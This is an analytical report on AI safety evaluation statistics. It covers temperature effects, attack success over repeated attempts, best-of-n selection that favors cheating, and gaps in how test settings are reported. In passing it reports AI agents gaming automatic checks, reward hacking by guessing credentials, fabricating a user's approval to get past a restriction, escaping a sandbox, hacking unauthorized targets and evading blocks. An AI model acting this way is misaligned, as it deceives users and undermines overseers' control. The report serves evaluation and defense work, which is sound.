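A plausible explanation for DeepSeek's increase is that the model makes many small random choices in the text it writes before it acts, and many of the resulting lines of thought lead to the trade. At temperature 0, it mostly follows one line of thought, which happens not to lead there. A single choice between two tokens could not produce so large an increase, because the less likely token stays below 50% at any temperature.

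The runs at temperature 0 were not exact copies, since DeepSeek made the trade in 16 of its 300 runs rather than in all or none. Most runs probably still followed nearly the same path, so they provide much less information than 300 independent runs would. If a model made no trades in 300 independent runs, its true rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. The same result at temperature 0 is little evidence of what happens at temperature 1.

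The experiment measures chance at only one step of an agent's run, not how chance builds up over the run, because the researchers scripted everything up to the decision. The three models that never made the trade may have learned to recognize this published scenario. Wording also mattered more than temperature in some cases. At a fixed temperature of 0.7, different wordings of the scenario moved Llama 3.3 70B from 0% to 88.7%, while the largest effect of temperature on any model was 48 points.

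Other agent tests found that temperature had little effect, but none is a good test of whether it changes an agent's own misbehavior. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) varied the simulated user's temperature, not the agent's. Attacks succeeded in 28.4% of trials at temperature 0 and 27.0% at temperature 1, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *From Storage to Steering* (2026), malicious instructions planted in an agent's memory worked nearly every time at all three temperatures, so the success rate could hardly have increased.

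Long interactions don't always magnify random differences. *SPINE* (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro under sustained pressure to abandon its position. Within 25 turns, the model gave in 91% to 93% of the time at each of four temperatures, though its wording varied. Temperature probably matters most when a model could easily go either way, and less when the situation pushes it strongly in one direction.

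Chance can make two agents' results differ even when the temperature is fixed. Libert and colleagues repeated batches of 300 runs and found that the rates varied by 3 to 10 points between batches. The variation was no smaller at temperature 0 than at higher temperatures. If the true rate were near 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest of six such batches.

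Rates can also change between test sessions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) measured how often models chose murder or data theft in simulated scenarios. In one comparison, an 8.3-point gap shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers tested both sides in the same session. They now test models together when they can, and otherwise rerun a reference model in each session to check that its rate has not changed.

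## Retries and best-of-n

An AI agent may respond differently to the same attack each time, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again. The success rate at *n* is the share of targets, such as harmful requests or scenarios with a hidden injection, for which at least one of *n* attempts succeeds.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

Suppose each attempt against one target succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

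$$\text{ASR@}n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 2%, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and an 87% chance within 100. A defense that halves *p* to 1% roughly doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs, but doesn't stop someone who can keep trying.

A test usually reports the average success rate across many targets, but that average doesn't determine the success rate after many attempts. The table shows three invented sets of targets, each with an average *p* of 2%. In the middle set, most targets have a *p* close to zero and a few have a much higher *p*.

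| Attempts | Every target has *p* = 2% | *p* varies widely | 2% of targets always fall, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 46% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 72% | 2% |

For a given average *p*, differences between targets always lower the success rate at *n*, because a target counts only once however many attempts against it succeed. When weak targets account for most of the successes, most of those successes are repeats. Putting the average *p* into the formula therefore gives the highest possible rate for independent attempts. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that rate, because *p* then rises from one attempt to the next.

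### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The simple formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. On Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

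All three figures fit almost exactly if attacks never succeed on 37% of targets and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success. Those assumptions give success rates of 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The fit doesn't prove that any target is safe, since 100 attempts on a target with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would all fail about 90% of the time.

What counts as an attempt also matters. In its system card for the model, Anthropic explains that Gray Swan took attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked on several models. Anthropic does not specify whether the 100 attempts repeat one attack or use different ones. Surviving different attacks would be better evidence that a target is hard to break, because a target that survives 100 repeats of one attack might still fall to another. The card has one set of results for instructions hidden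 in data and another that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks, and The Decoder doesn't specify which set its figures come from.

The card's tests with Shade define attempts differently, because Shade learns from its failures. Against Opus 4.5 as a coding agent with thinking on, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded, and 10.0% of scenarios had at least one success within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that second figure would be 45%, and an attacker that learns should do better. The successes must therefore be concentrated in a few scenarios. If a tenth of the scenarios account for all the successes, attempts on those scenarios succeed about 3% of the time.

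A safeguard can make each attempt less likely to succeed without protecting any more targets from an attacker who keeps trying. In the same card's computer-use tests, safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%. Within 200 attempts, however, at least one attack succeeded in 85.7% of test cases without safeguards and 92.9% with them, a difference of one case in 14.

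### Newer models

Anthropic has since replaced this benchmark. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that the new one has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and gives these results:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports rates of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 after 15 attempts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its card.

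These rates aren't comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the attacks are different and 15 attempts are far fewer than 100. If attempts are independent, Opus 5's 2.0% at 15 attempts implies a rate at 100 attempts between 2.0%, if no attack could ever succeed in the remaining scenarios, and about 13%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable.

The Decoder reports that in a separate browser test of 129 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with the safeguards of Anthropic's products, and 3.7% succeeded without them. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations users meet, up to about 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable even with the safeguards, at 95% confidence.

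For some of the newest models, the headline results cover only one attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons works. In November 2026, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works could be anywhere from 5.7% to almost 100% for Gemini 4 Neon, and from 1.4% to 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly harder to break with one attempt, but these figures can't show whether it also resists a persistent attacker better.

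### Power laws and how to extrapolate

In many tests, the success rate keeps rising slowly as the number of attempts grows. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the success rate of repeated jailbreak attempts roughly follows a power law in the number of attempts, over many orders of magnitude. This is surprising at first, because the chance that all *n* attempts fail on any single target, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law.

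Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the slower growth to the differences between targets. After *n* attempts, targets with a *p* far above 1/*n* have almost certainly fallen, while most of those with a *p* far below 1/*n* have survived. The share of survivors is therefore roughly the share of targets whose *p* is below 1/*n*. If the share of targets with a *p* below some small number *x* is proportional to *x<sup>α</sup>*, the share of survivors follows a power law:

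$$1-\text{ASR@}n \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is a constant, and a small *α* means that many targets have a *p* very close to zero. With an *α* of 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of survivors. The middle column of the first table has this *α*, and the share falls from 54% at 100 attempts to 28% at 1,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, a power law can arise only if enough targets have a *p* close to zero. Llama 3 8B had too few such targets, because every harmful prompt in the data worked on it within the allowed number of attempts, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

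Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict the results of large attacks from small tests. They call their method SABER, a name it happens to share with the coding-agent safety test mentioned earlier. The tester makes *n* attempts at each harmful request and counts the successes. The tester then fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for how *p* varies between requests, which supplies an estimate of *α*. The last step extends the measured success rate from *n* to a larger number of attempts *N*:

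$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests work within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% at 1,000.

A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its *p*, treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed, even if its true *p* is 1 in 500. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests, across three kinds of attack, two chat models and two automatic judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The simpler method was off by 12.04 percentage points on average and SABER by 1.66. In one case, where the true rate was 92.6%, the simpler method predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

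The ranking of two attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was ahead after a single attempt, but another had overtaken it by 15. At 1,000 attempts, the first had succeeded on 75.2% of requests and the second on 92.6%. A developer that tested both with only one attempt per request might have focused on defending against the less dangerous attack.

Feng and colleagues also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, they predicted that succeeding on 95% of requests would take 466 attempts per request, and the true number was 484. Two other predictions were off by 12% and 19%.

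*SABER*'s curve has no group of targets with a *p* of exactly zero, so it predicts that attacks will eventually succeed on every target, even if some are out of reach. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to a stronger attack and found that a single Beta distribution did not fit. Some requests worked on nearly every attempt, while a large share never worked in 100 attempts. The researchers had to add a separate group of targets with a *p* of zero. A request that failed 100 times could still have a very small *p*, so the size of this group is partly a guess.

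This choice makes a large difference for Opus 4.5. A power law fitted to its results at 10 and 100 attempts has an *α* of about 0.25 and predicts a success rate of 79% at 1,000 attempts. The mix in which attacks never succeed against 37% of targets predicts 63%, however long the attacker continues. Both fit the published figures, and only a test with more attempts could decide between them.

Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer will seem to fail on 39% of requests within 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues treat the attack, the model's answer and the judge's verdict as one random process, so their method predicts how often the judge will report a success. In one of their comparisons, changing only the judge lowered the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 97.6%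 to 88.0%. Testers who report success rates at large *n* should therefore check the successes by hand, especially when only one attempt on a target succeeded.

### The US government's test of repeated attempts

Both of those studies used chat models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an early test on agents, described in its January 2025 publication *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI attacked agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by placing hostile instructions in the data they read while working in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich.

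CAISI chose five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most serious was to steal the user's files, delete them and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had the same 57% chance each time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. Some combinations of attack and scenario must therefore have had a very low chance of success.

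CAISI also found large differences between tasks that were not visible in the average. The agent often ran a malicious script but rarely completed the data theft. Testers therefore need the success rate after *n* attempts for each kind of harm, since a rise in the average could come entirely from harmless emails.

Better attacks raised the success rate more than repetition did, so repeating a weak attack many times is a poor substitute for testing a strong one. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one.

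If attackers try enough times, a report that someone broke a model is uninformative by itself. CAISI helped analyze a competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and they broke every model at least once. That averages about 19,000 attempts per model, so at least one success would be very likely even if only 1 attempt in 5,000 worked.

### Any success, every success and selection

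An attacker usually needs only one success, while someone who relies on an agent needs it to work every time. If an agent completes a task in 90% of runs, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten runs, but succeed in all ten only 35% of the time. A defender's chance of resisting all *n* attempts is 1 minus the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts.

When tasks vary in difficulty, an agent solves fewer of them at least once, and more of them every time, than it would if all were equally hard. Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agent succeeded in 34.4% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times, because it nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

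Retries and best-of-*n* are also different. Someone who retries stops at the first success, so they must be able to recognize one. With best-of-*n*, they make all *n* attempts and then choose one, so the result depends on the selection rule. A perfect rule finds a success whenever at least one of the *n* attempts succeeds, while a rule no better than chance only matches the success rate of a single attempt, however large *n* is.

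Neither method undoes what the agent did in the discarded runs. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of sending an unwanted email in each run. Over ten runs, the chance that it sends at least one is about 40%, even if the user keeps a run in which it sent none. Discarded runs do no harm in a sandbox (a sealed test environment), but they can if the agent is using a real email account.

### How selection can favor cheating

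Selection can also raise the share of misbehavior in the work that a user receives. Suppose an agent passes a task's automatic check honestly in 20% of runs, passes it by cheating in 5% and fails in the other 75%. A user who makes one run has a 5% chance of receiving a cheat. Now suppose the scaffold makes ten runs and returns one that passed, chosen at random. At least one run passes 94.4% of the time, and one in five passing runs is a cheat, so the user receives a cheat 18.9% of the time:

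$$\left(1-0.75^{10}\right)\times\frac{0.05}{0.20+0.05}\approx 0.189$$

The agent has not become more inclined to cheat. The selection rule has discarded failures, which are mostly honest, and kept the cheats. How far this goes depends on the rule:

| How the user gets the result | Honest pass | Cheat | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Ten runs, a random passing run | 75.5% | 18.9% | 5.6% |
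| Ten runs, cheats score highest | 54.2% | 40.1% | 5.6% |
| Ten runs, the rule detects and rejects cheats | 89.3% | 0% | 10.7% |

The highest-scoring attempt may well be a cheat, for example when an agent copies a known solution while its honest attempts contain small errors. But selecting the top-scoring attempt makes honest results much more common, and it is a clear improvement if the selection rule can detect cheating. The user's risk depends mainly on how good the check is.

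Selection is more harmful on hard tasks, where honest passes are rare. If the agent passes honestly in only 1% of runs and passes by cheating in 5%, five of every six passing runs are cheats. A user who runs the agent ten times and picks a passing run, if there is one, receives a cheating run 38% of the time. The problem is smaller if the agent cheats every time on a few tasks and never on the rest, because more runs then don't make cheating on any task more likely. Testers therefore can't predict the misbehavior rate after selection from the rate per run alone. They would have to apply the user's selection rule and examine the runs it returns.

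In Gray Swan's tracker, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. With ten runs per scenario, the average chance of at least one cheat could be as low as 8%, if the model always cheats in some scenarios and never in the others, or as high as 57%, if it cheats at the same rate in all of them. The chance that a user receives the result of a cheating run also depends on how many honest runs pass the same check.

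Reinforcement learning selects in a related way during training, by strengthening the behavior of high-scoring runs. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes training tasks that gave the model a login screen but no password, so runs that guessed one scored better. The guessing spread to other tasks. In a later test with login screens, all of Anthropic's production models tried to guess or find credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tampered more seriously with the test machine in about 20% of runs.

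Anthropic then audited its computer-use training environments and found that about half rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. It removed these environments from future training until it could improve them. The original checks had missed some of the problems because Anthropic had used older models that couldn't find the hacks. It has since found that weaker models discover more hacks when given much more computation. A developer can therefore use extra attempts to find flaws in a check before training rewards a model for exploiting them.

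Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in only about 0.06% of its sampled coding runs during training, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. It tried to cheat far more often than that, so a tester who counted only the rewarded cases would greatly underestimate how often it tries.

### What failed attempts cost an attacker

The success rate at *n* doesn't penalize failed attempts, but failures may set back a real attacker. A company may notice a suspicious request and close the account, or an administrator may see a failed attack and repair the weakness. CAISI likewise recommends tests with many attempts for cases where attackers can repeat an attack without significant cost.

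A small extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of ending the attack for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

If *p* is 2% and failures have no consequences, an attacker who never gives up will eventually succeed. If each failure has a 1% chance of ending the attack, the attacker's overall chance of success drops to 67%. It drops to 17% if that chance is 10%, about the same as for nine attempts without consequences, and to 4% if it is 50%. A reported success rate of 87% at 100 attempts greatly overstates the risk to a target that detects one failure in ten and then stops the attack.

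The objection is much weaker when the attacker can practice elsewhere. An attacker can test attacks on another account or on their own copy of an agent, then try the successful one on the real target. CAISI's new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces that the red team had not used to develop them, which suggests that practice can carry over. The relevant number is then the chosen attack's success rate on its first real use, which may be far higher than the average success rate of the practice attempts.

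Attackers who use prompt injection also don't need to target anyone in particular because, as Anthropic notes, a single hostile text on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works on 0.2% of readings, it compromises about 20 of them. The average *p* is enough for this estimate because the attacker cares about the total number of successes, not about breaking a particular target. Losing one victim's account doesn't stop the attack on the others, though the website's owner might remove the text after the first reports.

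### Ordinary use as a long series of attempts

Rare misbehavior can also appear without an attacker or deliberate retries, because each user's run is another chance for it to happen. If an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. If people then run the agent a million times a day, it will happen about 100 times a day.

Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, as well as test runs, and found behavior this rare. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model got around a restriction to pursue what it took to be the user's goal. In one case, it needed a user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation in which the user approved. A run usually contains many outputs, so the share of affected runs could be higher than 0.01%. Some of these actions did no harm, because a separate safeguard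 blocked them.

An outside tester also saw Fable 5.1 use a compiler to read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic considered the incident minor because the model didn't hide what it had done or change anything outside the test. But a tester who ran only a few hundred trials would probably not have discovered that the model could get out of the sandbox this way.

Such actions can be much more common in tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the 19 actions in 10 of 122 cyber evaluation runs, or about 8%. The agents had unrestricted internet access and no cyber safeguards, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use. Even at this rate, a tester who made only ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no unauthorized actions.

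Testers can also find rare events by searching the records of past runs. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

Repeated runs can still miss rare behaviors. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs. If the behavior occurs once in a million runs, the tester needs about 3 million. Anthropic accepts that some behaviors are too rare to measure well with any feasible number of test runs, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral tests.

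## What test reports disclose and why they leave settings out

A reader can work out what a test might have missed only if the report gives the number of runs, the reasoning effort and the limits on each run. Recent reports often give some of these settings and leave out others.

### What recent reports give

The table compares six tests. The first five appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes work by outside groups. The sixth is *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an academic test of hacking. A dash means the text describing the result does not give the setting.

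| Test | Reasoning effort | Limit per run | Temperature | Runs and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: getting around a blocked action | maximum | – | – | share of runs, without the number of runs |
| OpenAI: unwanted actions in office software | – | – | – | rate, without the number of runs |
| Gray Swan: prompt injection | – | – | – | at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
| Apollo Research: falsifying data | – | – | – | 17 of 10,000 runs |
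| AISI: attacks beyond the assigned target | – | – | – | 60 of 499 runs |
| AgentCyberRange: hacking | given for 2 of 6 agents | 150 or 500 steps, and two hours | – | 3 runs, scored by average and by any success |

AgentCyberRange is the only test of dangerous capability in the table, and the only test there with stated limits. AISI's study of token budgets also measured capability, and it reported its effort level, caps, attempts and scoring rule. Testers may state limits more often in capability tests because a tight limit obviously stops an agent from finishing a hard task, whereas the effect of a limit on misbehavior is easier to overlook.

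OpenAI reports rates at maximum effort for five of its misbehavior tests. In the first test in the table, a second model blocks one of the agent's actions as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. For the office tests, OpenAI doesn't state the effort level, but it reports results with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask for approval. The policy, which users get by default, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%.

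The effort level can change how two models compare. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max, while the older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at xhigh. The gap between the models is 13.4 points when both run at xhigh, but 22.9 points if Astra at max is compared with GPT-5.5 at xhigh. Part of Astra's rise from xhigh to max may come from longer reasoning.

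The number of runs matters most when the result is zero. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents attempted very hard hacking tasks near a second, easier target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's text does not give the number of runs. However, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, which implies at least 400 cases, since one case in fewer than 400 would round to at least 0.3%. If those cases were independent runs, Astra's true rate of attack is probably below about 0.75%.

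Anthropic states many of its settings once for a whole group of tests. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), the capability scores in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are averages of five runs at max effort with default sampling, unless the card notes otherwise. Digital Applied also reports that in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench, a safeguard switched the task to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, so the score listed for Fable 5 on that test partly measures the older model.

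Developers have become more open about repeated attacks. VentureBeat reports that the attack success rates in OpenAI's card for o1, 6% for harmful text and 5% for malicious code, came from single attempts. The security company Promptfoo later found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in long conversations. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for that model had no equivalent figures. The Astra card does include figures for repeated attacks. Prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts at an estimated rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also plots Astra's resistance to jailbreaks against the number of attempts.

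### How a stated setting can still mislead

AgentCyberRange contains 15 web applications, with 110 weaknesses in total, and eight simulated company networks. Liu and colleagues ran each agent three times on each application and network, and they report two scores whose names both begin with "Pass@3". One is the average over the three runs, and the other counts anything the agent achieved in at least one run. On the web applications, GPT-5.5 has an average of 16.06% but scores 28.18% on the other measure, so a reader who sees only "Pass@3" can't tell which score is meant.

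A third score, "Pass@1", apparently covers only the first run, and it changes the ranking. On the networks, Claude Opus 4.7 ties for fourth place on Pass@1, with 12.20%, but comes second on its average, with 15.04%.

Readers also need to know how often a limit stopped a run. Each run was limited to 120 minutes. GLM-5.1's runs on the networks averaged 111 minutes when the agents got no hints, while GPT-5.5's runs averaged 85. With an average of 111 minutes, no more than about 15% of GLM-5.1's runs can have ended within an hour, so the limit probably cut off many of them. Part of GLM-5.1's low score may therefore reflect a slow connection to the model instead of a lack of skill. The test software records why each run ended, but the published results don't show how many runs reached the time limit.

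Testers also need a rule for refusals. Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 runs on safety grounds, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its success rates. For a multiple-choice test of hard-to-find biological know-how, OpenAI reports both a plain score and one that counts every refusal as correct. Astra's plain score was 63.33%, below the 80% expert score that OpenAI uses as its warning threshold, but its score with refusals counted as correct was 90.00%. The second score is an upper bound on what the model could do if it never refused, while the plain score is closer to what a user would get.

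### Mistakes in published settings

Even when developers state a setting, they sometimes get it wrong. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at max effort. This implied that more reasoning kept helping up to the highest level. Two days later, Anthropic corrected the effort level to high, which is below max. It also corrected the model's name on figures in three sections. Two weeks after that, it corrected the description of another test, because the card described a grading change that the published runs had not used.

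The card for Claude Opus 4.8 had a larger error. Six days after publishing it, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section. Anyone who had already repeated the test in that section with the 1M limit might have measured a lower score and blamed the model or the scaffold. OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores themselves 19 days after publishing the Astra card, because it had misconfigured the test.

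These slips suggest that people often copy settings into reports by hand, separately from the results. The developers could correct the wrong descriptions because they had stated settings to compare with the actual runs. If a report gives no effort level, an outsider who gets a different result can't tell whether effort is the reason.

### Why settings go missing

Most omissions seem to occur because testers use default settings they inherited and want to report a single number. Cost is a weaker explanation, because it accounts for testing only one setting but not for failing to report which one.

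Varying settings takes a lot of agent time. Liu and colleagues planned 432 runs on the networks alone, with six agents, eight networks, three levels of hints and three runs of each combination. At the average lengths they report, those runs would take about 650 hours, and two more effort levels would have tripled that. They used their extra runs to vary the hints instead, which is a reasonable choice. But stating the effort level of the other four agents would have added only a few words to a table that already gives the version of every scaffold.

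Testers also rarely need to run every combination of settings, because one set of long, repeated runs gives the results for smaller token budgets and fewer attempts. Only changes to effort and temperature need new runs. Five runs of each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks cost about $3,550 per model, so testing five effort levels would cost about $17,750. A large developer could easily afford that, but a university group might not be able to. For outside testers, time can be a tighter limit than money. Apollo, for example, had only three days with Astra.

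Default settings probably explain more of the gaps in reporting. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 ran at xhigh effort and Opus 4.7 at max. The paper gives no effort level for the other four agents, which presumably ran at their software's defaults. Liu and colleagues matched the prompts and step limits, but their main comparison still includes two agents at or near their highest effort and four at an unknown level. Someone could look up the defaults from the version numbers, but only if the providers still publish documentation for those versions.

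Testers who can't set the temperature can accurately report "default sampling". This is worth stating because a reader who can set the temperature needs to know whether the testers changed it, but the testers may feel that they have nothing to report.

The same effort label can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. OpenAI found that Astra reasons much less at medium effort than GPT-5.6 Sol does. This affected a test of how well a monitor can detect misbehavior by reading only the agent's reasoning. At medium effort, the monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol on almost every task. When OpenAI compared runs with similar amounts of reasoning, the gap was smaller, and on three kinds of task it largely closed for longer reasoning. Part of the gap at medium effort therefore came from Astra reasoning less.

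The label is still useful because anyone repeating the test has to send the same request. To compare two models, a reader also needs to know how many reasoning tokens each one used. OpenAI compares samples with similar amounts of reasoning when it measures how well models obey instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among samples with 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning, Astra obeyed in 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

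Many models now adjust how much they reason. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Opus 5* lists thinking as "adaptive (always on)" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The amount of reasoning can vary a lot at a fixed effort level. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a forbidden target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra reasoned much less than usual, and some successful attacks at the highest effort levels contained no reasoning.

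Testers can't fully control this behavior, but they can measure it afterwards by counting tokens, and the AgentCyberRange software already logs token use. This works even when the reasoning is hard for outsiders to read, as with Astra, where AISI found that as many as 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long runs.

Readers and developers also like a single number, because it fits in a headline and makes models easy to rank. noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* gives two results per model for a test in which agents work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The gap between the models hardly changes in percentage points, but GPT-5.6 Sol left about 4 times as many tasks unsolved as Astra after one attempt and about 39 times as many after four. Readers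 couldn't have seen that change if the post had given only one result per model.

OpenAI has partly moved away from single scores. In its card for GPT-5.6, it said it would show performance as a curve across effort levels. This shows that a major developer can publish results at several settings, so preferring one number is a habit that developers can change.

Commercial motives are harder to assess. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* calls developers' benchmark tables marketing first and comparison tools second. It notes that on some tests OpenAI compared Astra with Mythos instead of Fable 5.1, the publicly available version with more safeguards, and disclosed this in a footnote. A developer could also leave out a setting because that setting makes its model look better. But a deliberate omission looks the same as a careless one, and Anthropic's quick corrections suggest carelessness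 more than concealment.

Security is a good reason to withhold working attacks, private test tasks and some details of safeguards, but disclosing an effort level or a number of runs would give an attacker almost no help. OpenAI states the effort level for its tests of unauthorized hacking, and Liu and colleagues publish their full prompts. Token counts might reveal what a model costs to run, but OpenAI already publishes estimated customer costs beside some of its biology results.

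### What rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring these details. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to running reproducible tests that bring out what a model can do, for example by adjusting how much computation it may use, and to providing enough computation for long runs and repeats. But the full report goes to the EU's AI Office. The public version can be a summary that leaves out commercially sensitive information, so a developer might comply with the code and still publish a card that omits the effort level.

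The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. It advises testers on how to choose tests, run them and report the results, but it is voluntary.

STREAM, a reporting standard researchers proposed in 2025, is more specific. It asks developers to state the exact model version, how they brought out its abilities, how many runs they made and how uncertain the scores are. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological danger. Tests of misbehavior need the same details, but the first table in this section suggests that reports on those tests leave them out more often.

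### The shortest record that allows a repeat

To repeat a finding, another tester must be able to run the same test and decide whether the new result agrees with the old one. For most agent tests, a record of seven items is enough if the tasks themselves are available. The last column shows how much of this record Liu and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 on the web applications.

| Item | What to record | GPT-5.5 in AgentCyberRange |
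|---|---|---|
| Model | exact version, active safeguards, any substitute model | exact version given, safeguards not given |
| Scaffold | name, version, prompt, tools | Codex 0.133.0, with prompt and tools |
| Effort | level requested, reasoning tokens used | xhigh, reasoning tokens not given |
| Limits | tokens, steps and time, and how many runs reached each limit | 150 steps and two hours, number of runs stopped not given |
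| Temperature | value, or "provider's default" | not given |
| Attempts | number per task, and what the agent learns between them | three independent runs |
| Scoring | counts, selection rule, treatment of refusals and excluded runs | 16.06% on average, and 31 of 110 weaknesses in at least one run |

By this standard, AgentCyberRange is one of the better reports, and its authors could fill most of the gaps from their logs.

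A token limit also needs a counting rule. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens and ten hours to process millions of similar items. They counted each output token double and each input token that the provider had stored from an earlier call as one-tenth. An agent that used 20 million stored input tokens, 1 million new ones and 1 million output tokens would exactly reach the limit, although the unweighted total would be 22 million. Sonthalia and colleagues also state that agents can check their remaining budget.

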